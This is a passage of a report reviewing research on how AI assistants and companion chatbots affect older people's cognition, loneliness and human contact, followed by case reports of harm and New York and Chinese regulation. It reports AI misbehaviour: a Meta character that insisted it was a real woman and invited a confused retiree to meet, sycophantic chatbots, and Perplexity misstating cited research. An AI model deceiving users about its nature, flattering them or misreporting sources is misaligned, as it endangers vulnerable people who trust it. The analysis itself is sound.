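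Results are mixed for people who already have memory problems. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a systematic review, describes five randomised trials. In one, with 66 participants, people with dementia who used a social robot gained 3.9 points on a version of a 30-point memory and thinking test, while the control group barely changed. In another, with 123 older people in rural areas who were at risk of dementia, a chatbot app improved cognition. Those who used the app more gained more, though people who are doing well may also find an app easier to keep using. In two trials, robots did no better than usual care or a human trainer.

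Studies with weaker designs have reported more consistently positive results. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* reports that 80 people with dementia had better memory scores and fewer symptoms of depression after 31 weeks of phone calls from an AI. It had no control group, so familiarity with the tests could account for some of the gain. Zhuo, Wang and Zhuo (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence–assisted visual art therapy improves cognition, anxiety, and depression*, studied 80 older people in China with mild cognitive impairment. Half took a 12-week art programme that used generative AI, and the other half continued their usual community activities. The researchers assigned people by neighbourhood rather than at random, and a new weekly activity might have helped without any AI.

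More trials are under way. Decentrialz's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Multi-domain Smartphone Intervention Incorporating Generative AI* is recruiting 300 healthy people aged 65 to 93 to test an app that combines generative AI with fitness tracker data and aims to prevent cognitive decline. Tundra Space's *A Large Language Model-Driven Daily Conversation Cognitive Interaction Platform* describes a trial of 12 weeks of spoken conversation for 75 people. The trial is aimed at older adults at high risk of dementia and is due to finish in June 2027.

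No published trial appears to have given older people an assistant for their own meals, letters and appointments for several months, then taken it away and compared them with people who never had one. Claims that assistants preserve or erode older people's abilities are therefore extrapolations from studies of fraction problems, of students, or of people who learned to use email in 2005.

### People whom online panels miss

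Luettgau and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues and Liu and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Joining requires creating an account, following written instructions on a screen and being willing to do typed tasks for pay. Luettgau and colleagues describe their sample as representative of the United Kingdom, meaning that it broadly matched the census on characteristics such as age and sex, but its older members were still people who do paid studies online.

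*Self-Experienced Cognitive Function in the Digital Era* (Smith, Splonskowski and Jacova, 2021), an earlier study, recruited 483 people aged 50 to 79 through a similar website, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Only 14.5% of them, about 70 people, were over 70. Participants were fairly skilled with computers, phones and tablets, averaging 9.7 on a scale from 4 to 12. BIT acknowledges that its own sample leaves out the digitally excluded.

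This could skew the results in either direction. Experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice, so people new to chatbots may be more cautious than the panels suggest. But those who trust an assistant may be less able to notice when it is wrong. They may also give it less information, as the older people in China did with their 16-character phone requests, and get worse advice. In the experiments on doing without AI, someone who reads slowly or sees badly might lose more when the help is removed, or might never have gained much from a side panel.

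Including older people in the same experiments would require a chatbot they can use and more work to recruit and prepare them. In *Bridging the Cognitive Gap*, voice input made a chatbot less tiring to use, but people aged 80 and over still found it much harder to use than younger residents did, and the researchers recommend designs that need no touch. If participants can't operate the chatbot, an experiment will measure how usable it is, not the effect of its advice. Researchers would also have to recruit through senior centres or door to door, as the Echo Dot researchers and the Seoul interviewers did, and then spend time on setup and practice before the study begins. This would probably cost more than recruiting online, where Liu and colleagues paid participants between $2.60 and $3.40 each.

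## Studies of loneliness and human contact

In the DeepMind trial, some people became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice after five days with a chatbot, but the researchers didn't record whether they then asked anyone less often. Researchers need to find out whether an assistant eases older people's loneliness, whether they then see or phone other people less, and whether either effect depends on how many people they had in their lives to begin with.

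An assistant could ease loneliness while reducing contact with other people. Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants, whereas contact can be counted. A widow who chats to an assistant every evening may feel better but stop ringing her sister. A loneliness questionnaire would show the improvement, but the drop in calls would appear only in a measure of contact, such as her phone bill. Most researchers who study older people have used only loneliness questionnaires.

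### Loneliness in older people

In *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots that hold conversations on their own. The participants had no cognitive impairment, and their average age across the studies was 78. Ten studies had usable loneliness scores from before and after people got the device. In their pooled results, loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.52. Average loneliness did not rise in any of the ten.

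Here, a standard deviation measures how much the changes in people's scores varied from person to person. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 64 people in 100 would report less loneliness afterwards than before, compared with 50 in 100 if the average had stayed the same. On a common three-question scale that runs from 3 to 9, the average score would fall by about 0.6 points.

Too few of the studies had a comparison group, so Satake and colleagues based this estimate on comparing people only with themselves at an earlier date. But people often join a study when they are unusually lonely, and many would feel better a few months later anyway. In a survey in Guangzhou, China, people who had lost someone close in the past year scored 0.86 points higher on the same 3-to-9 scale than others in similar circumstances. If that gap closes as grief eases, a study that recruited newly bereaved people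 could find a fall of more than 0.6 points without giving them any device.

Participants also knew that they had received a device, and may have wanted to please whoever gave it to them. People can also welcome researchers' visits in themselves, and may have done so in the Echo Dot study. Satake and colleagues rated one of the 17 studies as high quality, ten as moderate and six as low. Half of the studies gave the device to 18 people or fewer, and the few controlled trials showed only small differences between groups.

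The effect on depression looked slightly larger, at 0.46 standard deviations. Scores fell by an average of 1.3 points on the 15-question scale that most of the studies used. One person's score has to change by about two points before the change can be distinguished from ordinary fluctuation.

The pooled result also includes no modern chatbots. Only one of the 17 studies tested a large language model, and its report lacked figures needed for pooling. The others used devices such as the Amazon Echo and Hyodol, a Korean doll-shaped robot that some users called their grandchild. Modern chatbots converse much better, which might make them better company or make people more attached to them. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, mapped 32 studies from 2020 to 2026 and still found the strongest evidence for older kinds of voice assistants,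 conversational agents and robots.

An earlier review included more randomised trials. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered nine studies of people aged 55 and over, six of them randomised. Loneliness fell significantly in six of the nine. The other three tested a single arts session with a robot, one week with a digital human on a screen, and robots that adapted to residents' cultural backgrounds. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of these interventions were too short. The studies were also small, averaging 32 participants, and trials that small often miss a modest effect.

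Most of the nine studies took place in long-term care homes and tested robots, including Paro, a robot seal that can't talk. They provide little evidence about how a chatbot on a phone affects someone who lives alone. Conversation may not be necessary to reduce loneliness. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* describes a study of a parrot-shaped robot that hatched from an egg and grew up. Its users' loneliness scores differed significantly from those of a control group. Some people may benefit from having something to look after.

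A few researchers have run randomised trials with people who live at home. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 and over who lived alone in or near Tokyo, and randomly chose some to have a small humanoid robot for four weeks. The robot reminded them of daily tasks and also put them in touch with human operators and relatives, so any reduction in loneliness may be due to that human contact.

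### The ElliQ robot in New York State

ElliQ is a talking robot that sits on a table next to a tablet. It starts conversations, tells jokes, suggests exercises and asks people how they slept. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving it to people aged 65 and over in May 2022. The following year, the office announced that ElliQ had reduced loneliness by 95 percent, according to the Altamont Enterprise article *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly*.

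The figure probably means that 95% of users reported feeling less lonely, even if only slightly, not that ElliQ had almost abolished loneliness among them. The state's other results, such as better sleep and fewer emergency room visits, also came from users' own reports.

ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, had used a similar method for its *2022 ElliQ Impact Report*. It asked users whether they agreed that ElliQ gave them companionship and made them feel less alone, and everyone either agreed or gave a neutral answer. People who receive a free robot and like the staff who installed it may hesitate to complain, so the lack of disagreement isn't very informative.

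*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* describes a survey of users in 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, including New York's. Of the 278 users approached, 173 replied, all of whom had used the robot for at least 30 days. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports that 80% of those who replied, or about 138 people, agreed that they felt less lonely. The share among all 278 would be 50% if none of the 105 who didn't reply felt less lonely, and 87% if all of them did. It is probably below 80%, because those who replied had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. Some users found the robot's unprompted remarks surprising or annoying.

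The state could have measured loneliness properly. According to WAMC (2023), a public radio station, applicants answered questions such as how often they felt that no one really knew them well, and the state could have asked them again after a few months. Fortune (2023) reported in September 2023 that just over 300 people had received an ElliQ, out of a planned 834. If the state had drawn lots to decide who got one first, it could have compared the first 300 with people still waiting, without denying anyone a robot. Fortune's count also makes it unclear whose answers the 95% is based on, since Altamont Enterprise describes the state's report as covering 800 users.

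The records of use are more convincing than the loneliness figure. People used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, totaling 23 minutes a day. Each use lasted about 45 seconds on average, closer to a passing remark than a long conversation. WAMC reports that more than half of the interactions were purely for company.

One recipient, Elicati, had lost her husband of 65 years and told Fortune she wondered whether she could have got through the following months without ElliQ. The robot kept her company, and when she fell in her TV room, it heard her and called her neighbour and then her daughter. Her account alone is not enough to tell how much her grief would have eased without the robot.

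None of these figures include visits or phone calls. The Altamont Enterprise cites researchers who worried in a 2020 paper that friends and relatives might spend less time with an older person if they believed a robot was meeting her need for company. A survey of users could easily miss this, because a user may not know why her son visits less often.

### Companionship and dependence in Guangzhou

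The survey in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, is closer to everyday use because its participants had chosen their own apps, mostly the Chinese chatbot Doubao. The 168 people who used AI for company were less lonely than the 259 who didn't, averaging 5.0 rather than 5.9 on the 3-to-9 loneliness scale, although they had fewer friends and relatives to turn to. When the researchers compared people with similar social connections, health, income and education, the gap grew to about 1.2 points.

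Users who depended more on AI were lonelier. The researchers measured emotional dependence with four statements, such as "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI", and averaged each person's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point of dependence was associated with a loneliness score 0.75 points higher. Once the researchers took dependence into account, how often people used AI had no clear link to loneliness. A man who chats every day but could easily stop may therefore be less lonely than one who chats twice a week and gets upset when the app is down.

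Based on the two results combined, the apparent benefit would end at a dependence score of roughly 4.3, about 1.6 points above the average of 2.7. A user with that score would be about as lonely as a similar person who didn't use AI for company. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one user in 25 would be that dependent.

These results could mean that AI eases loneliness for most users and worsens it for a few, or that loneliness leads people to depend on AI rather than the reverse. The gap between users and non-users is also uncertain. The survey counted people as users only if they had sought company from AI in the past three months, so those who had given up on it earlier because it didn't help counted as non-users. This would make AI look more helpful than it is. The researchers also recruited participants through community health centres and their activities, which the most isolated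 people are least likely to attend. Like the LLM-D12 questionnaire, the dependence questions don't show whether people had lost other sources of support.

### Trials with adults of all ages

In Pew's survey, only 1% of Americans over 65 used a chatbot for companionship, so it is hard to find enough older users to study. The larger trials recruited adults of all ages, and their results may not hold for people in their seventies.

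Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations so that some versions joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the person, as if seeking a relationship, while others were more formal than usual. They randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or politics.

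After a month, people with the relationship-seeking versions were no better off than people with the formal ones in emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social ties). The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, and the trial was large enough to make a difference above about 0.10 unlikely. Both figures are far below the 0.35 in the review of older people. But everyone in this comparison had a chatbot, so it shows only that a warmer one didn't help more. People who talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

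People became more attached to the warmer versions. They were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. The warm versions also became less appealing over time, and their lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to like the chatbot less but miss it more. These participants may not be a distinct type of user. Liking fell for 41% of all participants and missing the chatbot rose for 68%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two changes were unrelated. Dependence, as this report uses the term, also requires that people lose other sources of company, which the researchers did not test for individual participants.

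A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), assigned 183 people, with an average age of 34, to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. However, only 155 people finished, about 78 in each group, which is too few to settle the question. A trial of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations but would often miss one of 0.35.

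People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to believe that it had improved their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score higher on a separate questionnaire about social health. The evidence of ElliQ's benefits calls for similar caution, because it comes mostly from what users believed ElliQ had done for them, and they often spoke of it as a person.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in 2025 in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT by text or voice. Those who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have talked for longer. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, the trial also had no group without a chatbot.

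### How a flattering chatbot changes the comparison

A chatbot could also affect people's relationships by making it seem like more work to deal with other people. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies that tested this with 3,075 American adults. The researchers compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that offered several points of view without taking sides.

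In one study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of two versions of a chatbot, one of which was sycophantic, and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make the other person understand, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, but the second is directly relevant to whether chatbots displace human contact. For example, a woman who has told a chatbot about a quarrel with her neighbour may no longer feel the need to ring her sister about it.

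The longest study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people chosen to match the American population in age, sex and ethnicity. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about matters such as whether to end a friendship. Those with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. That gap is equivalent to about one person in five giving a score one point lower. The two groups did not detectably differ in how much time they spent with other people.

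Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction by raising their standards. People who used the neutral version felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points. Among those who used the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points, and they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

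The trial doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people less satisfied than using none. The researchers tracked social satisfaction during the three weeks, but the group without AI answered surveys only at the beginning and end. The neutral chatbot was also artificial, because a second model removed any leftover praise or agreement from its replies. Ordinary chatbots are probably somewhere between the two versions. The researchers also chose topics on which the user might be in the wrong, where flattery does the most damage, rather than requests such as a soup recipe, which give a chatbot little to flatter.

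People may not avoid sycophancy when given the choice. In another of the five studies, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 55% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Most of them said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Displacement, or lonely people choosing AI

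In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer than any of the trials. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and did so again about a year later. The average age at the start was 30. People who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship with AI may lower wellbeing by displacing human contact.

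The links between intensity of use, time with others and wellbeing are weak. People one standard deviation higher in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing through human contact of about 0.02 standard deviations, too small for most people to notice.

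Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. Most of the others had left the recruitment website, so the researchers couldn't contact them. At the start, those who answered both surveys had used chatbots less intensively and had lower wellbeing than those who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for such differences statistically, but they couldn't measure what happened to the 743 people who dropped out.

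Zhang and colleagues also asked about time with other people only in the second survey. Suppose that heavy users spent four hours a week with others at that time and light users spent seven. Heavy users might have spent about seven hours a year earlier and lost contact because of AI, or they might have spent about four hours all along and been more likely to choose AI because they had little company. Only a measurement at the start could tell these cases apart.

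Even a baseline survey would leave some doubt about whether chatbots replace human contact. A man whose wife dies between the two surveys would lose most of his daily contact and might start talking to a chatbot because of it. In the data, his contact would fall as his chatbot use rose, just as it would if the chatbot had replaced human contact. Random assignment deals with this problem because bereavements would be about as common in the groups with and without a chatbot.

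Researchers also need to measure how much contact people have. If Ibrahim and colleagues had asked only about satisfaction, their result could have been mistaken for evidence that people were withdrawing from others. The table compares the main studies on these points.

| Study | Random assignment | Measured before and after | Contact with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satake and colleagues, pooled studies | Not used in the estimate | Loneliness | No validated measure |
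| Guangzhou survey | No | No | Size of network, asked once |
| Kirk and colleagues | Between warmer and more formal chatbots | Yes | Questionnaire on social ties |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Yes | Questionnaire on social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Between styles of chatbot | Yes | Self-reported time |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Wellbeing only | Self-reported time, at the end only |

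None of these studies used call records or a log of visits. People's own estimates of their time with others could easily miss a small change, such as one fewer phone call a week.

Random assignment also has weaknesses. Someone who chats with Replika for ten minutes a day because researchers are paying her may never come to prefer it to talking with her sister, and a trial of a few weeks can't show what happens over years. Long follow-ups of people who chose a companion for themselves have the opposite weaknesses, so if both kinds of study found that people phoned their friends less, the evidence that companions displace human contact would be much stronger.

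### People with few connections

Defenders of AI companionship can argue that a chatbot doesn't displace human contact for people who have nobody to call, but compensates for missing company, and so should help isolated people most. The Guangzhou survey allows a partial test of this argument, because the researchers also scored people's connections from 0 to 30, based on how many relatives and friends they were in touch with, could confide in and could ask for help. The table shows the loneliness scores their statistical model predicts for people with relatively few, typical and relatively many connections.

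| Connections (0–30) | Not using AI for company | Using AI for company | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

The gap is more than twice as large for people with few connections as for people with many, which is consistent with the compensation argument. But going by the table, AI users with few connections are also less lonely than non-users with many (5.06 against 5.35). If AI caused the whole difference, a chatbot would reduce an older person's loneliness more than a much larger circle of family and friends would. It seems more plausible that part of the gap reflects who uses AI. For example, people with few connections who take up a chatbot may tend to be more cheerful or resourceful than those who don't. The researchers also point out that people with many connections are less lonely to begin with, which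 leaves less room for a difference.

A score of 12 works out to about two relatives or friends for each question, while someone with nobody to call would score close to zero. Fewer than a quarter of the participants scored below 12, so for the most isolated people the argument depends on extending a trend beyond most of the data.

The sycophancy study gives the argument less support. If a flattering chatbot mainly competes with existing relationships, it should do more harm to people who have more of them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the strength of people's social networks made no difference to the main outcomes, such as their preference for taking problems to a chatbot. They did not report whether it made a difference to satisfaction with social life.

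Loneliness can push people who have nobody to call to seek company, for example by joining a lunch club, and a chatbot that eases the loneliness might keep them at home. The Replika trial gives slight evidence against this. After one week and after two, people who chatted with Replika reported a stronger wish for company and support than people who played word games, but by the third week there was no difference. The researchers didn't record whether anyone actually sought company.

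An assistant also can't replace everything other people do. Meredith Osta, who runs a volunteer service for older people near Albany, told the Altamont Enterprise about a woman who had to ask her landlord to be her emergency contact because she had no one else. ElliQ might keep that woman company every evening, but it would have no neighbour or daughter to call if she fell.

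## Case reports of harm and the rules that followed

A trial can miss a rare but serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people would have about a one in ten chance of including anyone harmed. Such cases come to light one at a time, when a family talks to a reporter, a doctor writes up a patient's case, or somebody sues.

### A chatbot that claimed to be real

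Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, died in March 2025 after falling on his way to meet Big sis Billie, an AI character created by Meta. He knew the character from Facebook Messenger and believed it was a woman. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, reconstructs the events from interviews with his family and the full chat transcript, which is only about a thousand words long.

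Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration to cook, even at home. By early 2025 he had spells of confusion. His wife booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. The chatbot introduced itself as an older sister, and at first he addressed it as one, but it soon turned the conversation romantic. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. When it professed feelings for him, he suggested they meet first. He then asked it repeatedly whether it was real. It assured him it was and gave him an address in New York.

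His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his son called the police. None of them knew whom he was going to see, and his wife feared someone meant to rob him. They found the messages the day after his fall.

Nobody disputes what the chatbot wrote. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it lets chatbots claim to be real people. A line at the top of the chat warned that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. "AI" remained visible in small type under the character's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

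The chatbot's contribution is harder to determine. A confused man might also have set off to meet a human scammer, and he could have fallen on any walk in the dark. His daughter thinks he would probably have given up the idea if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. The transcript partly supports her view, since he asked where it lived only after it had reassured him. He wasn't an obvious candidate for an AI companion, because he had a wife at home, two children, and Thai friends he messaged late into the night.

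Four months after the man's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta characters. They routinely offered themselves as love interests, often suggested meeting in person unprompted, and insisted that they were real. This test is better evidence about the product than a single transcript because it rules out a one-off response to one man's confused messages. Meta's internal chatbot rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, did not restrict claiming to be human or proposing a meeting. After questions from Reuters, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic talk with children but kept those that allowed it with adults.

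### Bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. For three months he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He hallucinated and spent three weeks in hospital, but he recovered and was still well two weeks after going home.

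He told the doctors he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. They never saw the conversation and suspect the answer concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer also included bromide, with a note that context matters but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. So the chatbot may have given him a reasonable answer to a question that never mentioned eating. The woman with diabetes who asks for a menu without mentioning her weight or medicines runs the same kind of risk.

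The man played a large part in what happened. He had studied nutrition at college, distilled his own water and followed a vegetarian diet so strict that he was deficient in several vitamins. Someone so keen to experiment might have found bromide without a chatbot. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a New York Post headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising a less dramatic report. But the doctors think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute.

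Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. That warning would probably have done little, because the man had no illness to diagnose when he started and may have thought he was asking about chemistry.

### A patient who researched his own cancer

Joe Riley, a 75-year-old retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had leukaemia and turned down the treatment his doctor recommended. He had not told his son Ben the truth about the cancer. According to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, Ben found out in the summer of 2025, when he read a doctor's warning in his father's online medical record that it might become too late for treatment.

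Riley had accounts with many AI tools and often used them to research his illness. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of AI failures, he reportedly used Perplexity, an AI search tool that cites its sources, to diagnose himself with a rare complication of his leukaemia. He then allegedly put off taking the recommended drugs for about a year. Ben alleges that Perplexity misstated the research it cited, and says the study's researchers confirmed this to him.

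Citations make an answer look as if somebody has already checked it, but they help only readers who open them. A retired neuroscientist is better able to read a medical paper than most patients, so if he didn't catch the error, a patient without his training would have been less likely to catch it.

It is uncertain whether AI changed what Riley did. The Times passage in Genetic Literacy Project's *Relying on your doctor or AI miracle cure, death and debilitation?* (2026) acknowledges that Riley, who was sceptical of doctors by default, might have refused treatment anyway. Ben also attributes some of what Riley did to his father's psychology, but in Cognitive Resonance's *The role of AI in the death of my father* he calls AI's role "non-trivial". Riley also had lung cancer and kidney disease, which makes it harder to estimate how much longer he would have lived with prompt treatment.

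CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued the company in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. He also argues that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. No court has tested his account yet, but the lawsuit may produce better evidence than the bromide case, because a court can order both sides to hand over their records, including the conversations, which the doctors in the bromide case never had.

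### Character.AI's bankruptcy

An assistant can also hurt people by disappearing, even if it never gave them bad advice. Character.AI, whose users Zhang and colleagues surveyed over a year, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in Futurism that investors once valued it at more than a billion dollars. The company was spending more to run the platform than it earned, and it also had large legal fees from lawsuits over alleged harm to young users, including deaths.

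Seven weeks later, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the buyer of the platform, with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under 18 will not move to the new owner. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete it at the end of the month.

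Adults have not lost the service, but for seven weeks they had no guarantee it would survive. The new owner could also raise the price or change how the characters talk. Companion users can't take the character to a rival service, which would have no record of their conversations, whereas someone who plans meals with a general chatbot could switch in an evening. Most participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to miss their chatbot more, so many users would probably be sad to lose a companion.

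Character.AI users can keep their chat histories only if a company they did not choose receives them. Harrison Dupré estimates that the sale of user data covers about 21 million people, at least 2.1 million of them minors, and says the data include location information and sometimes deeply intimate conversations. Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale. Character.AI denies that it is selling information to a data buyer and says it is moving the records so that people can keep using the service.

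Few older people are likely to have used Character.AI, since so few use a chatbot for company. But the same thing could happen to ElliQ. Only one company makes it, and if that company failed, people who talk to ElliQ every day could not find the same companion elsewhere.

### What a single case can show

A single case can prove that a route to harm exists. The transcript of Wongbandue's chats with Meta's chatbot shows that a small "AI" label does not stop everyone from mistaking a character for a person. It also shows where Meta could have interrupted the events that led to his death, for example by stopping the chatbot from claiming to be real or from inviting him anywhere.

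Case reports can't show how often a harm happens. If 40 million people asked a chatbot about their health in a year and it seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, there would be 400 victims. If it harmed one in 10 million, there would be four. Newspapers might report three or four cases either way, because most of the 400 victims or their families would never connect the harm with the chatbot or would not tell a reporter.

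Case reports probably overrepresent unusual harms. The doctors found the bromide because their laboratory's test counted it as chloride, which produced a result so odd that they called the poison service. If a woman lost 3 kg over three months on a chatbot's low-calorie menus, there would be no such clue, and her doctor might blame her age or appetite.

Reports of benefit have the same limits. On a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog, a hospital doctor describes a patient whose chatbot made a dramatic recommendation because of one mildly abnormal test result. The chatbot overreacted, but it also led the patient to look at the results and ask a doctor, who could put the number in context. In an essay recommended by Longreads (2025), a daughter describes how her mother found the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek "more humane" than her doctors. The mother's comfort may have been real, but it is not evidence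 that the advice was sound. Elicati's ElliQ called for help when she fell, which is a clearer case of benefit.

Outcomes may have depended partly on whether the doctor knew about the chatbot. The Johns Hopkins patient told the doctor what the chatbot had advised. Riley's doctor didn't know that he was consulting AI, and the man with bromide poisoning at first said that he took no medicines or supplements. Three cases are too few to establish this, but doctors can easily ask patients whether they have consulted a chatbot.

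### New York's law on AI companions

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. The legislation dates from that spring, before Reuters published its investigation in August, so it wasn't a response to Wongbandue's story. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to clearly notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must come at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires the companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

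The law is still in force, but its future is uncertain. The law firm Nelson Mullins explains in its summary, *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, that a federal executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold funding from states with onerous rules. It does not have the force of an act of Congress, so the courts would have to settle any conflict.

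Wongbandue lived in New Jersey, so a New York law might not have covered him. Even if it had, he would have received a clearer version of the notice he already had. His whole conversation was short enough to read in about five minutes, so the three-hour reminder would probably never have appeared. The law requires the operator to give a notice, but it doesn't forbid the chatbot from contradicting that notice a few messages later, and it doesn't restrict flirting or invitations.

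The health cases fall outside the law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for research or technical assistance, so Perplexity would almost certainly be exempt. ChatGPT is harder to classify now that it can remember its users, but asking it a single question about chloride doesn't amount to a relationship. The man with bromide poisoning would also have learned nothing new from a reminder that ChatGPT isn't human.

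Older Americans ask chatbots for medical advice far more often than they use them for companionship. A companion law therefore leaves out the more common use, as well as three of the four individual cases described here. Lawsuits such as Winters's are one of the few ways to hold a company responsible for bad health advice. New York's law also does not address what happens to users when a companion service closes or changes hands, so it would not have helped Character.AI's customers.

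### China's rules and their provisions for elderly users

China has gone further. At the end of 2025 its government released a draft regulation on human-like AI services, which targets addiction and other psychological harms, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026). Five agencies published the final Measures on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026), and the Measures took effect on 15 July. The agencies' concerns included emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users.

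Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, summarised the draft's provisions for elderly users shortly before the final version appeared. Providers would have to help these users set up an emergency contact, and promptly notify that person of any threat to the user's life, health or property. They would also have to offer psychological help or a route to emergency services. The draft banned services that simulate an elderly user's relatives. Draft provisions can change before a rule takes effect, so these show what regulators wanted, but not necessarily what companies must do now.

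The emergency contact might have helped Wongbandue more than any notice. His family could see he was leaving but didn't know his friend was a chatbot, and a message from Meta would have told them. But Meta's system would first have had to detect the danger, which is difficult in a conversation that seemed to be about a visit and a kiss. Still, he had mentioned a stroke and confusion, and the chatbot had sent him an address. A company could program its system to flag that combination.

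It is less clear whether the ban on simulating relatives would have applied, because Big sis Billie called itself his older sister but didn't impersonate a real member of his family. A strict reading might also cover products that people like, such as Hyodol, the Korean doll that some older users call their grandchild. The draft provisions would probably not have helped Riley or the man with bromide poisoning, because they were looking for facts, not a relationship.

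### The proposed American study

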